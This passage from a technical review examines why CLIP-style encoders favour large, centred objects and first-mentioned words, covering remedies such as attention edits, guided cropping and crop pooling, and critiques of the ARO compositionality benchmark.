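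$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-x\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The second term penalises the total weight, so the solution uses few words. For a photograph of a table and a centred dog, the highest weights are 0.121 for "table", 0.035 for "desk" and 0.034 for "dog", and "puppy" also appears. When the dog is at the edge, the weight for "table" rises to 0.145 and no word for a dog is among the top eight. The penalty sets very small weights to zero, so a concept missing from the list may still be weakly represented in the embedding.

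SpLiCE describes only the finished embedding, so it can't show at which stage the encoder lost the dog. Chew and colleagues therefore compared attention maps from the last layer. In their example, the class token attends mainly to the table, while some of the patch vectors attend to a bottle and a socket elsewhere in the photograph. They conclude that the patch vectors contain the off-centre objects and that the class token loses them when it pools the patch vectors.

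Attention maps are only indirect evidence for this, because a high attention weight doesn't prove that a vector identifies the bottle. Training a classifier on the patch vectors, as Abbasi and colleagues did on the final embedding, would test this directly. The explanation also applies only to encoders with a class token. SigLIP pools differently and still has a gap of 27.5 points, and Chew and colleagues leave the cause in such models open.

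### Size tests that leave position free

Centre bias makes any size test harder to interpret if large objects also tend to be central, as they probably do in the COCO photographs and in VL-CheckList. SI-Score doesn't have this problem because its objects stay in the centre.

The large object's position varies in ComCO, but Abbasi and colleagues don't report results separately by position. Even when placement is random, the large object is closer to the centre on average than the small ones. An object half as wide as the frame fits only if its midpoint is in the middle half of the picture, while a small object can sit in a corner.

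Judging by the GRID gaps, this correction seems minor for ComCO, where the large object leads by a wide margin, but the What'sUp gaps suggest it could be larger when objects compete. A test on two-object images that vary size and position independently and include every combination would give a proper estimate.

### Shifting attention without retraining

If pooling loses the object, changing only the pooling should bring some of it back. Chew and colleagues tried this by editing the class token's attention in the last layer. The class token attends to itself as well as to the patches, and the weight on itself brings back what it had already gathered in earlier layers. They set that weight to zero and scaled up the others until they again summed to one. With $A_{0,j}$ as the class token's attention to patch $j$, $A_{0,0}$ as its attention to itself and $N$ as the number of patches, the new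 weights are

$$\tilde A_{0,0}=0,\qquad \tilde A_{0,j}=\frac{A_{0,j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}A_{0,k}}$$

Suppose the class token gives 60 percent of its attention to itself, 30 percent to the central patches and 10 percent to the outer ones. After the edit, the central patches get 75 percent and the outer ones 25 percent. Both groups now contribute more to the result, but the central patches still get three times as much attention as the outer ones, so the edit doesn't correct the imbalance between centre and edge.

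A second remedy is to mark the objects in the picture. Earlier research had found that drawing a red circle around an object directs CLIP's attention to it. Chew and colleagues used the GroundingDINO detector to find the objects in each photograph, then drew red boxes around them. The table shows centred and off-centre accuracy (%) on What'sUp for the four models on which they tried both remedies.

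| Model | Unchanged | Self-attention removed | Red boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 / 31.9 | 76.2 / 49.2 | 54.2 / 21.8 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 / 76.7 | 94.3 / 77.3 | 87.6 / 76.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 / 10.5 | 68.6 / 25.2 | 59.0 / 23.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 / 46.0 | 89.5 / 48.9 | 81.0 / 56.5 |

Removing self-attention raises the two small models' scores on off-centre objects by 17.3 and 14.7 points. These gains are better evidence for the pooling account than the attention maps are. The edit doesn't change the patch vectors that enter the last layer, so those vectors must already have contained the information that helped the model name the second object.

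The two large models gain only 0.6 and 2.9 points, a small part of their gaps. Perhaps the imbalance among patches matters more in these models, or information about the object fails to reach the class token in earlier layers, which the edit doesn't change. On the smallest GRID objects, the average over the four models rises by about half a point in both positions and the gap stays the same, as expected, since the edit keeps the relative weights of the patches. The edit adds almost no computation but works only for encoders with a class token. According to Chew and colleagues, averaging the patch vectors instead fails because CLIP's final projection was trained only on the class token.

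Red boxes have much less predictable effects. EVA02 ViT-L/14 improves by 33.9 points off-centre, to 69.0 percent, and loses only 2 points in the centre. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 loses 10.1 points off-centre and nearly as many in the centre. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap between the two sets narrows from 17.5 to 10.9 points, but only because the model gets worse on centred objects. Averaged over all 17 models, off-centre accuracy rises by 7.7 points and centred accuracy falls by about 7. On the smallest GRID objects, the boxes lower accuracy for all four models in both positions, possibly because the red lines cover much of the area around an object one patch wide.

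The boxes also require a separate detector that finds the object first. Someone who has one can go further and cut the object out.

### Cropping to the object

Saranrittichai, Munoz and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping*, proposed GC-CLIP, a method for giving a picture a single label. CLIP first classifies the whole picture and keeps the five best categories. OWL-ViT, a detector that accepts any category name, then finds the best box for each. GC-CLIP enlarges the highest-scoring box somewhat, crops the picture to it and has CLIP choose again among the five categories.

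For a picture $w$ pixels wide and a box $b$ pixels wide, the enlarged crop is $b+\alpha(w-b)$ pixels wide. With the usual $\alpha=0.2$, a 60-pixel box in a 224-pixel picture becomes a crop of about 93 pixels. Accuracy on small objects was usually better with some cropping than with none, but it dropped consistently when $\alpha$ was 0.1 or less. This agrees with Taesiri and colleagues' finding that CLIP does poorly on tight crops.

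Saranrittichai and colleagues' main test set has 12,419 ImageNet images, of which 2,334 show an object whose bounding box covers at most 20 percent of the image. The table gives the percentage accuracy on these small objects. They also tried averaging the scores over 11 crops. Random crops keep 90 to 100 percent of the image's width, and guided crops range from the detector's box to the whole image.

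| Model | Whole picture | 11 random crops | One guided crop | 11 guided crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 52.83 | 53.47 | 55.18 | 56.00 |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.75 | 58.05 | 58.65 | 59.81 |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.78 | 64.70 | 66.02 | 66.92 |

Random crops are a useful control because tiny changes in framing can change CLIP's answers. When Saranrittichai and colleagues took ten such crops of each picture, the ViT-B/32's answer changed at least once for about 40 percent of them. Averaging alone removes some of that noise, but guided crops gain more, so locating the object also helps.

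On the full set of images, one guided crop usually lowers accuracy slightly and changes it by at most about half a point. Saranrittichai and colleagues then limited the share of the image the object could fill, raising the limit from 5 to 100 percent in steps of 5. GC-CLIP's advantage over ordinary CLIP was largest at the low limits and shrank as they included larger objects. The gains are less consistent on images from CUB, a set of 200 bird species, in which the bird appears small. There, one guided crop raises ViT-B/32's accuracy from 49.57 to 51.44 percent but leaves ViT-L/14's at 62.16 percent.

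Cropping itself causes some errors. In one picture, CLIP labels a distant space shuttle as a missile once the crop excludes the ground far below it. The method also can't recover the correct category if CLIP left it out of its top five, which happens for about 12 percent of all pictures with the ViT-B/32. It runs the detector once for each of the five candidates. A single run for all five takes less compute but lowers accuracy on small objects, for instance from 56.00 to 54.71 percent with the ViT-B/32 and random crops around the object.

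Cropping removes competing content and also spreads the object over more patches, so these gains can't show which of the two matters. Results from language models that read a whole grid of image tokens, rather than one pooled vector, hint that covering more patches matters more. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) measured how often such models find a small target as the number of tokens along its side increases. Recall rose gradually, reaching one half at about 0.3 tokens per side for Gemma 4 and 1.3 for Gemini 2.5. Adding up to 640 grey line segments per megapixel as clutter hardly changed recall.

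A cup that fills a sixteenth of a 224-pixel picture spans 1.75 patches per side in a ViT-B/32, more than any of these models needed to find half of the targets. This suggests that a contrastive encoder misses such a cup because of pooling rather than the patch count, though grey segments distract less from a target than a dog does. Patch count doesn't fully explain recall among the language models either, since Gemini 3.8's recall was 58 points higher than Gemini 2.5's on the same images with identical token grids.

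### Covering the picture with crops

Guided cropping suits a task with one correct label per picture. A search engine has to index a photograph before anyone types a query, so it can't know which object to crop to. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *DetailCLIP*, addressed this case. (Chew and colleagues also tested a model called DetailCLIP, but that is a different system from 2025.)

The researchers first measured the problem on LVIS, which has the same photographs as COCO but labels 1,230 categories, many of them small objects. Each query is a category name. If 50 photographs contain a toothbrush, Recall@1 is the share of those 50 that appear in the top 50 results, and Recall@5 is the share in the top 250. They formed subsets by limiting how large the largest annotated object in each photograph could be.

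| Largest object covers at most | Recall@1 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the image | 8.63% | 18.60% |
| 32% | 7.52% | 17.45% |
| 10% | 5.75% | 14.66% |
| 3.2% | 4.92% | 12.16% |
| 1% | 3.98% | 11.48% |

Recall@1 falls by more than half from the first row to the last. The cap applies to the largest object, so the photographs in the last row contain no large annotated object that could crowd out the small ones. The drop therefore suggests that small objects are hard to retrieve even without a large object in the same photograph. The comparison isn't clean, because each subset contains different photographs and a different mix of categories. Zhang and colleagues also warn that LVIS lacks many labels, so some large objects may be present without an annotation.

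Their remedy cuts each picture into 166 overlapping crops at six scales: the whole picture, then 4, 9, 16, 36 and 100 progressively smaller windows. The aim is that every object above a minimum size fits entirely inside some crop that it fills well enough for CLIP to recognise. The unmodified image encoder turns each crop into a vector $u_i$, and a small transformer merges the 166 vectors into one vector $v$. For each category name with text embedding $w$, training minimises

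$$\bigl(s(v,w)-\max_i s(u_i,w)\bigr)^2$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity. The merged vector should match "cup" as well as the best single crop does. Training needs the dataset's list of category names but no boxes and no labels for individual pictures.

The table gives Recall@1 in percent for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. In the last column, the search keeps all 166 vectors and scores each picture by its best crop. Zhang and colleagues built CLEVR-DS, a set of rendered scenes with up to 50 objects each. Unity-Retail is a set of synthetic shop scenes.

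| Dataset | Categories | Whole picture | Merged vector | 166 separate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-DS | 138 | 13.81 | 33.46 | 33.21 |
| Unity-Retail | 16 | 35.74 | 55.21 | 52.40 |
| COCO | 80 | 56.74 | 62.63 | 59.40 |
| LVIS | 1,230 | 15.12 | 15.29 | 22.00 |

With a ViT-B/32, the gain on CLEVR-DS is much greater for scenes with only small objects (from 4.43 to 14.66 percent) than for scenes with only large ones (from 13.57 to 16.33). Part of the improvement comes from training on images like those in the test. When Zhang and colleagues trained a similar module on the whole-picture vector, without crops, recall on the mixed CLEVR-DS scenes rose from 10.61 to 15.90 percent, compared with 22.54 percent with crops. Crops made from the true bounding boxes would have reached 32.44 percent, so even a thorough set of windows does much worse than crops based on the objects' actual locations.

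On LVIS, the merged vector gains almost nothing, while the 166 separate vectors gain nearly 7 points. The crops evidently contain the information, and merging loses it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gain depends on how complete a dataset's labels are, but both results use the same incomplete labels. One possible reason for the loss is that a single vector of 768 numbers can't stay close to the best crop for each of more than a thousand names. If so, better pooling would help only up to a point, and searching for many kinds of small objects would require more than one vector per picture.

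Keeping all 166 vectors takes 333 kilobytes per picture, compared with 2.2 for the merged vector, and each retrieval takes 4.9 milliseconds instead of 1.3. Both versions encode 166 crops to index a picture, which takes about 166 times as much computation as ordinary CLIP. Merging the vectors adds very little to that.

### Recognising every object in a photograph

Multi-label recognition, the task of listing every category in a picture, can be used to count the objects CLIP misses. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, found that CLIP typically responds to about one object per COCO photograph, although the photographs contain 2.9 labelled categories on average. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because they turned CLIP's scores into probabilities with a softmax. These probabilities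 sum to one, so no more than one category can exceed 50 percent.

They also measured mean average precision, a score averaged over categories that is high when photographs containing a category rank above those that don't. CLIP reached 36.9 percent on COCO, against 78.5 for an ordinary network trained with full labels. CLIP can score higher than this. The larger CLIP model that Chen and colleagues used to generate training labels started at 64.9 percent on COCO's training photographs.

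Chen and colleagues' ranking of COCO categories by CLIP's accuracy doesn't follow object size. Baseball bats are among the ten easiest categories and refrigerators among the ten hardest. Baseball gloves are also among the hardest, though they often appear in the same photographs as bats. A model that identifies only one category per picture would find the bat and miss the glove. Chen and colleagues conclude that CLIP focuses on the most prominent object and treats the others as context. This is consistent with the suspicion that the preference for large objects in photographs is partly a preference for the subject.

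Their method adapts CLIP in two steps and needs a collection of unlabelled photographs. In the first step, CLIP scores each whole photograph and 20 random crops of it. The method subtracts a small margin from the crops' scores to limit false positives, then keeps the highest score for each category. If CLIP misses a spoon in a photograph of a whole kitchen, a crop of the table can still add the spoon to the labels. This raised the quality of the labels from 64.9 to 70.6 percent on COCO.

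In the second step, the method builds training pictures by shrinking photographs that have one prominent object and pasting them onto other photographs. The labels of each composite combine those of its parts. Chen and colleagues then removed the pooling layer from a CLIP ResNet-101 and froze the rest of the encoder. They trained a small module to read the encoder's grid of image features, and this training needed only one pass through the data.

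Better labels alone weren't enough to overcome CLIP's tendency to name only one object. The module also had to train on composites, which clearly showed several objects. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a simpler dataset with 20 categories, the improved labels scored 88.3 percent, and a module trained on them without composites reached 88.6. Adding composites raised the score to 91.1, and a further adjustment of the labels raised it to 91.4.

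On COCO, the adapted model reached 72.5 percent, compared with 70.3 for the best earlier method without labels in Chen and colleagues' comparison. It detected an average of 3.4 objects per photograph, slightly more than the labels contain. Because the encoder stayed frozen, its feature grid must already have contained enough information to recognise many of the objects that CLIP's own scores had missed. This supports the view that pooling loses objects in a convolutional encoder too, although Chen and colleagues didn't train the same module on the pooled vector for comparison.

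The adapted model needs no crops after training. It processes a photograph in 14.6 milliseconds, compared with 55.8 for the original CLIP in the same test. But the new module outputs one score for each category on a fixed list instead of an embedding that can be compared with a caption. The model can therefore list a dog and a cup but can't score "a dog next to a cup".

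## How the order of objects in a caption changes the text embedding

When a caption lists several objects, its embedding usually resembles the first one most. This first-mention preference is the text encoder's counterpart to the size preference, and Abbasi and colleagues measured it in much the same way. Their captions only list objects, as in "dog and cup and fork and book", so grammar gives no object a special role.

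### Which object the caption resembles most

The text-based object retrieval test uses no images. The text encoder embeds the whole list, then embeds a separate caption for each object in the dataset, such as "dog", "cup" or "horse". The match is the single-object caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the list's embedding. A match with "dog" counts for the first position in the list, and a match with "fork" counts for the third.

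The table gives the results for four-object ComCO captions, in percent.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP DataComp | 71.13 | 16.26 | 8.74 | 3.87 |
| CLIP LAION | 63.96 | 21.59 | 10.68 | 3.76 |
| CLIP Roberta | 44.03 | 23.73 | 18.07 | 14.18 |
| NegCLIP | 51.63 | 28.92 | 14.86 | 4.59 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 50.31 | 20.74 | 14.45 | 6.79 |
| SigLIP | 58.11 | 21.16 | 10.99 | 9.73 |

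An even split would give each position 25 percent. As in the image test, these shares cover only the objects in the caption, so they don't measure how often the nearest match was something else.

Two rows of the table need correcting. The OpenAI row adds up to only 92 percent. It matches the ViT-B/32 row in the appendix except for the third object, which the appendix lists as 15.45 percent, and even with that value almost 7 points are missing. The first object would still lead wherever those points belong. For CLIP Roberta, *Analyzing CLIP’s Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* reports 34.03, 28.73, 21.07 and 16.18 percent instead. Both versions add up to 100, but 34 percent fits better between the model's first-object shares for three objects (43.60) and five (28.86). Its preference for the first object is therefore probably weaker than the table suggests.

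The first object also has the largest share in lists of other lengths. Depending on the model, its share is 59 to 71 percent with two ComCO objects, 29 to 69 percent with five, and 54 to 83 percent with four SimCO shapes. For four of the eight models, the last SimCO shape has the second-largest share, so the share doesn't always fall steadily with position.

Part of the preference may come from the test itself. The single-object captions have their object at the start, so because of the position embeddings, "dog" alone may be more similar to a list that begins with "dog" than to one that ends with it. Testing single-object captions that put the name after some neutral words would show how much this matters.

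CLIP's training also never compares one caption with another, so some researchers distrust similarities within one modality. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the best results on the usual few-shot classification and retrieval tasks don't require assuming intra-modal misalignment. But its evidence concerns images, so it doesn't settle how far to trust similarities between captions.

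### Captions that people wrote

On COCO captions, the first of four objects still has the largest share for every model, but its lead varies widely.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP DataComp | 57.68 | 17.68 | 12.75 | 11.88 |
| CLIP LAION | 67.89 | 13.76 | 8.26 | 10.09 |
| CLIP Roberta | 40.78 | 23.30 | 20.39 | 15.53 |
| NegCLIP | 38.69 | 22.11 | 17.09 | 22.11 |
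| OpenAI CLIP | 35.24 | 21.90 | 20.48 | 22.38 |
| SigLIP | 49.47 | 26.84 | 12.11 | 11.58 |

OpenAI's model is only mildly biased toward the first object and treats the other three almost equally. Its percentages are consistent with a sample of 210 captions, which would put the first object's share between about 29 and 42 percent with 95 percent confidence. LAION's percentages are consistent with 109 captions, which would put the share between about 59 and 77 percent, so the difference between the two models is too large to be chance.

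The LAION model also has the stronger preference on ComCO, with a share of 64 percent compared with 48 percent for the OpenAI model, which has the same ViT-L/14 architecture. Training data is therefore a more credible explanation here than for the size preference, where the difference between the models reversed in photographs. But the two models are nearly equal on four SimCO shapes (68 and 67 percent), so the difference may depend on the vocabulary.

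People also tend to begin a caption with its subject. The embedding of "a man holding a cup beside a table" might resemble that of "man" because the sentence is about him, not because "man" comes first. Researchers can't separate these two effects using COCO captions, but they can use the plain lists in ComCO, provided that each object appears equally often in each position.

### What a classifier can read from the embedding

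Abbasi and colleagues repeated their classifier test on the text embeddings, with one classifier for each object position in the caption. For example, the classifier for the fourth position should predict "book" from the embedding of "dog and cup and fork and book". The table gives each classifier's accuracy on held-out four-object ComCO captions. Guessing would again be right 1.4 percent of the time.

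| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 87.17 | 30.60 | 31.69 | 74.49 |
| ViT-L/14 (DataComp) | 99.46 | 22.82 | 32.93 | 58.18 |
| ViT-H/14 (DFN) | 99.76 | 31.74 | 35.29 | 54.82 |
| ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 88.24 | 24.23 | 28.30 | 49.82 |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION) | 98.89 | 31.64 | 20.90 | 47.76 |
| NegCLIP | 98.73 | 28.05 | 30.83 | 43.82 |
| CLIP Roberta | 99.60 | 26.27 | 26.20 | 36.51 |
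| SigLIP | 97.27 | 72.51 | 33.25 | 5.79 |

The first object is again the easiest to identify from the text embedding. In every CLIP model, the last object is easier to identify than either of the middle ones, although it is the least likely to be retrieved in the retrieval test. The gap is largest in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, where accuracy is 74 percent for the fourth object and about 31 percent for the second and third. SigLIP's accuracy instead falls steadily from the first object to the last, where it is close to chance.

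As with the small objects in an image, low scores for the middle objects don't necessarily mean that the embedding has lost them. If the embedding recorded "cup" and "fork" but not which came first, the classifier for the second position would be wrong half the time.

When a caption names only two objects, the embedding records their order. The classifiers identify the first ComCO object in 97 to 99.9 percent of these captions and the second in 85 to 97 percent. If the embedding held both names but not their order, the classifiers would be right about 50 percent of the time.

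That reasoning would fail if the captions always listed objects in a fixed sequence, such as alphabetical order, because a classifier could then identify the first object from the names alone. SigLIP's results make a fixed sequence unlikely. On SimCO captions with four shapes, its classifier for the last position is right 6.5 percent of the time, about the same as guessing among 17 equally common shapes. With a fixed sequence, one shape would come last in almost a quarter of the captions, and a classifier could do much better by always predicting that shape.

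### How an object can be readable but carry little weight

A classifier can detect an object from a caption's embedding even if the retrieval test never returns that object. Suppose the embedding of "dog and cup and fork and book" has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with "dog" and 0.15 with "book", and lists without a book always score between 0.08 and 0.12 with "book". A classifier with a threshold of 0.13 would always detect the book, but the retrieval test would still return "dog" because 0.60 is larger than 0.15.

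A trained classifier can amplify a small but reliable signal. It can also learn a separate direction for "book in fourth place", which may differ from the embedding of "book" alone. Retrieval can do neither, so a classifier can detect an object reliably even when that object contributes very little to the similarity score.

Image-caption matching is closer to retrieval in this respect. The image embedding supplies the weights, which are not adjusted for each caption. If the image embedding contains little information about the book, a weak "book" signal in the caption embedding adds almost nothing to the matching score, even if a classifier could detect that signal reliably.

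### A longer template weakens the pattern

Abbasi and colleagues repeated both tests with more elaborate captions that give each object its own adjective and closing phrase, such as "a stunning dog with its radiant glow" and "a mesmerizing cup with bold contours". They report that the results closely resemble those for plain lists, but the figures only partly support this.

The retrieval table for the longer template has an extra column, which appears to give the percentage of captions whose nearest match is an object they mention. The remaining columns break down those captions by the matched object's position. The results below are for four ComCO objects.

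| Model | Mentioned object retrieved | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.01 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION) | 10.19 | 42.66 | 34.16 | 17.09 | 6.09 |
| CLIP Roberta | 14.99 | 43.03 | 24.29 | 19.72 | 12.96 |
| NegCLIP | 19.41 | 30.36 | 30.38 | 24.39 | 14.86 |
| ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 21.62 | 43.69 | 24.57 | 16.78 | 14.59 |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 28.78 | 35.25 | 31.55 | 19.19 | 13.86 |
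| ViT-L/14 (DataComp) | 31.36 | 39.21 | 30.74 | 20.94 | 9.11 |
| ViT-H/14 (DFN) | 52.87 | 47.87 | 20.54 | 22.72 | 8.87 |

Most models now retrieve an object that isn't in the caption more often than one that is. When a model does retrieve an object from the caption, it is most often the first one, except with NegCLIP, which retrieves the first and second equally often. The first object's lead is generally smaller than with plain lists. For example, DataComp's share for the first object falls from 71 to 39 percent.

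SigLIP's 100 percent is meaningless because it is based on very few captions. The model retrieves a mentioned object for less than 6 percent of captions in every dataset and at every number of objects. Its best result, 5.88 percent for pairs of SimCO shapes, corresponds to nine captions out of 153. Yet a classifier trained on SigLIP's embeddings of the four-object ComCO captions correctly identifies the first object 99.9 percent of the time. The embeddings therefore contain information about the first object, but it has almost no influence on which single-object caption is nearest.

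With SimCO shapes, the preference reverses in some models. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 matches the second of two shapes in 60.5 percent of its successes, whereas with plain lists it matched the first in 75.8 percent. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and NegCLIP, which derives from it, also match the second shape more often. When the caption has four shapes, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 retrieves the first one least often, at 16 percent. The LAION and DataComp models still retrieve the first of four shapes more than 60 percent of the time.

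The reversal for pairs comes from few captions, which may not be well balanced. There are 153 ways to choose two of 18 names and 816 ways to choose three, ignoring order, and the success rates for SimCO are all multiples of 1/153 for pairs and 1/816 for triples. Each combination therefore probably appeared in only one order, so a name that tends to be matched in any position could have inflated the share of the position it usually held. Testing each pair in both orders would remove that problem.

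The classifier results give more support to the claim that the pattern persists, at least for the first object. For every model, the classifiers identify that object in over 96 percent of the longer four-object ComCO captions. For six of the eight models, they also identify both middle objects more accurately than with plain lists. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, accuracy on the second object rises from 31 to 89 percent. Each position in the longer captions has its own adjective, which helps a classifier tell the second object from the third, so these models' low scores with plain lists probably came in part from confusion about order. Accuracy drops somewhat on both middle objects for CLIP Roberta, and from 73 to 39 percent on the second object for SigLIP.

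The last object loses its advantage over both middle ones in every model except NegCLIP and CLIP Roberta, possibly because a descriptive phrase now separates it from the end marker, from which CLIP takes the text embedding. In a plain list, the last object is right next to that marker. With five ComCO objects, accuracy on the last one drops to about 1 percent in six models but is 45 and 69 percent in the other two. The ComCO column for the last object may contain an error, since the same six models have 18 to 55 percent accuracy on the last of five SimCO shapes.

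### The claim that CLIP ignores word order

CLIP has a reputation for treating captions as bags of words, meaning unordered collections, which seems inconsistent with how much its text embeddings depend on order. The reputation comes largely from ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark that Yuksekgonul and colleagues built with more than 50,000 test cases.

ARO has four tasks, and each asks the model to choose the correct caption for a picture.

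- Visual Genome Relation has 23,937 cases that swap the two objects in a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse".
- Visual Genome Attribution has 28,748 cases that swap two attributes, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door".
- COCO Order and Flickr30k Order offer the original caption and four shuffled versions, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. On the other two tasks it would be right half the time.

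For the relation and attribution tasks, Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose pairs of objects that both take up a good part of the picture, then cropped the image to the smallest box containing both. Few of the failures can therefore be due to objects being too small to see. CLIP scored 63 percent on relations and 62 percent on attributes, a little better than guessing. It scored 46 percent on COCO Order and 59 percent on Flickr30k Order.

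They also shuffled the words in every caption of a standard retrieval test and found that most models lost little accuracy. A model can evidently find the right photograph in this test without using word order.

A bag-of-words model would give all five captions in the order tasks the same score. CLIP scores the original caption highest two to three times as often as chance would, so order does affect its scores, but it doesn't reliably score the correct order highest.

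### Can a model pass without seeing the picture?

Wu, Li and colleagues, in *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, raised an objection to the benchmark. Many of ARO's wrong captions are implausible or ungrammatical, so a model can reject them without looking at the image. They tested this with text-only language models, which predict each token of a sentence from the ones before it. For a caption with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, they calculated

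$$-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and chose the caption with the lowest value, the one the language model found least surprising.

| Model | COCO Order | Flickr30k Order | Attribution | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, without images | 95.28 | 96.26 | 76.57 | 85.07 |
| CLIP, in the same tests | 47.73 | 59.12 | 61.35 | 59.79 |

The smallest version of GPT-2, a text-only language model from 2019 with about 117 million parameters, nearly solves ARO's order tasks and beats CLIP on all four ARO tasks. A high ARO score is therefore weak evidence that a model connects word order to the picture.

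The objection matters most for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on captions with swapped words. That training had raised CLIP's scores from 63 to 81 percent on relations and from 46 to 86 percent on COCO Order. Wu and colleagues trained their own NegCLIP and examined the attribution cases that an average of three larger language models got wrong, about 15 percent of the data. Their NegCLIP scored 74.9 percent overall and 61.7 percent on these hard cases. CLIP fine-tuned on COCO without swapped captions scored 63.2 percent overall and 60.4 percent on the hard cases, so NegCLIP's advantage fell from 11.7 points to 1.3.

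Training on swapped captions may have made NegCLIP somewhat better at matching captions to images, though Wu and colleagues conclude that it learned only which sentences are likely. In the hard cases, the wrong caption is the more plausible one, so a model that had learned only plausibility should do worse than before. NegCLIP did slightly better.

The objection shows that a model can do well on ARO by recognising unlikely sentences. CLIP still does badly, which makes its poor scores harder to dismiss. However, a test of whether CLIP connects an attribute to the right object should use two equally plausible captions.

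### Order is readable, but matching doesn't use it

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on rendered scenes with equally plausible captions in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, published at ICLR 2026. For example, a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle comes with that description and with "a blue square and an orange triangle". CLIP chose the correct caption 56 percent of the time on CLEVR, a dataset of simple coloured shapes, and 51 and 50 percent of the time on two datasets of rendered animals. The bag-of-words finding therefore holds even when the wrong caption is as plausible as the right one.

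They then trained linear classifiers on each encoder's embeddings separately, one for each kind of object, to predict that object's attribute, such as the colour of the cube in "blue cylinder and red cube". The test set contained combinations that hadn't occurred in training. Accuracy was 99 to 100 percent on text embeddings and 95 to 99 percent on image embeddings. For text, it stayed above 80 percent as the number of objects grew. So each embedding records which attribute belongs to which object, but this information has almost no effect on the matching score.

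The result is slightly weaker than it appears. Koishigarina and colleagues compare the classifiers with random guessing, which would be right 12 percent of the time with eight colours, but a classifier that knew only which two colours appeared could reach about 50 percent. They also deliberately trained encoders to act as a bag of words, recognising every attribute without linking it to an object. Classifiers still reached 85 percent on the text embeddings from these encoders and 66 percent on the image embeddings. An encoder can evidently retain some of the links without being trained to, so the meaningful baseline for CLIP's text encoder is 85 percent rather than 12 percent.

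### Why a preference for the first object doesn't amount to grammar

A simple model shows how an encoder can respond strongly to order and still fail to link attributes to objects. Suppose it gives the first content word in a caption a weight of 4, the next 3, then 2 and 1, and adds up the weighted words. Four captions of the orange square and blue triangle would get these embeddings:

| Caption | Orange | Square | Blue | Triangle |
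|---|---|---|---|---|
| "orange square and blue triangle" (right) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| "blue triangle and orange square" (right) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| "blue square and orange triangle" (wrong) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| "orange triangle and blue square" (wrong) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All four embeddings differ, so this encoder isn't strictly a bag of words. But the embeddings of the two right captions add up to (6, 4, 6, 4), and so do those of the two wrong ones. All four embeddings also have the same length. The right captions therefore have the same average matching score as the wrong ones for any image embedding, so the two right captions can't both score higher than both wrong ones.

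Now suppose the square is large, so that the image embedding is (3, 3, 1, 1). The matching scores are 0.98 and 0.65 for the right captions and 0.82 for both wrong ones. The encoder chooses correctly if the right caption starts with the large object and incorrectly if it starts with the small one. Reordering a right caption changes its score by 0.33, twice the gap between the higher-scoring right caption and the wrong ones. Word order can also affect the embedding of a relation without encoding the relation itself. If an encoder gives "horse" more weight than "grass" because it comes first, that weight shows which word came first but not which one eats the other.

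The first-mention preference is therefore compatible with near-chance results on swapped attributes. But CLIP's text embedding must contain more than this weighted sum if the captions in Koishigarina and colleagues' tests varied which object came first. A linear classifier given only the weighted sum could not separate the right captions from the wrong ones in the table, yet their classifiers were almost always correct.

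They also tried to make the matching score reflect this information by multiplying the text embedding by a learned matrix, leaving both encoders unchanged. They trained the matrix using captions with swapped attributes. This improved results on ARO, COCO and SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose wrong captions are fluent and sensible. The gain on ARO could partly reflect sentence plausibility, as with NegCLIP, so SugarCrepe is the more useful test.

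*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (Peng, Uselis and colleagues), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, tests whether such improvements extend to attribute-object pairings not seen in training. On synthetic data, accuracy fell steadily as the share of new pairings rose, so some of the reported progress may come from memorised pairings.

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, attribute the problem to comparing the whole image and caption with a single cosine similarity. Matching image regions to caption segments instead greatly improved results on compositionality benchmarks without changing the pretrained encoders. "Orange square" can then be compared with the part of the image that shows the square, wherever the phrase appears in the caption.

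## Where the preference for the first-mentioned object comes from

Abbasi and colleagues trace the first-mention preference back to the image encoder. Their transfer hypothesis is that the image encoder favours large objects and captions tend to name large objects early, so contrastive training teaches the text encoder to favour whatever comes early. The image encoder's preference for large objects probably comes from pooling, so the open questions are whether captions tend to name large objects early and whether training transfers the preference to the text encoder.

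### How a size preference could become an order preference

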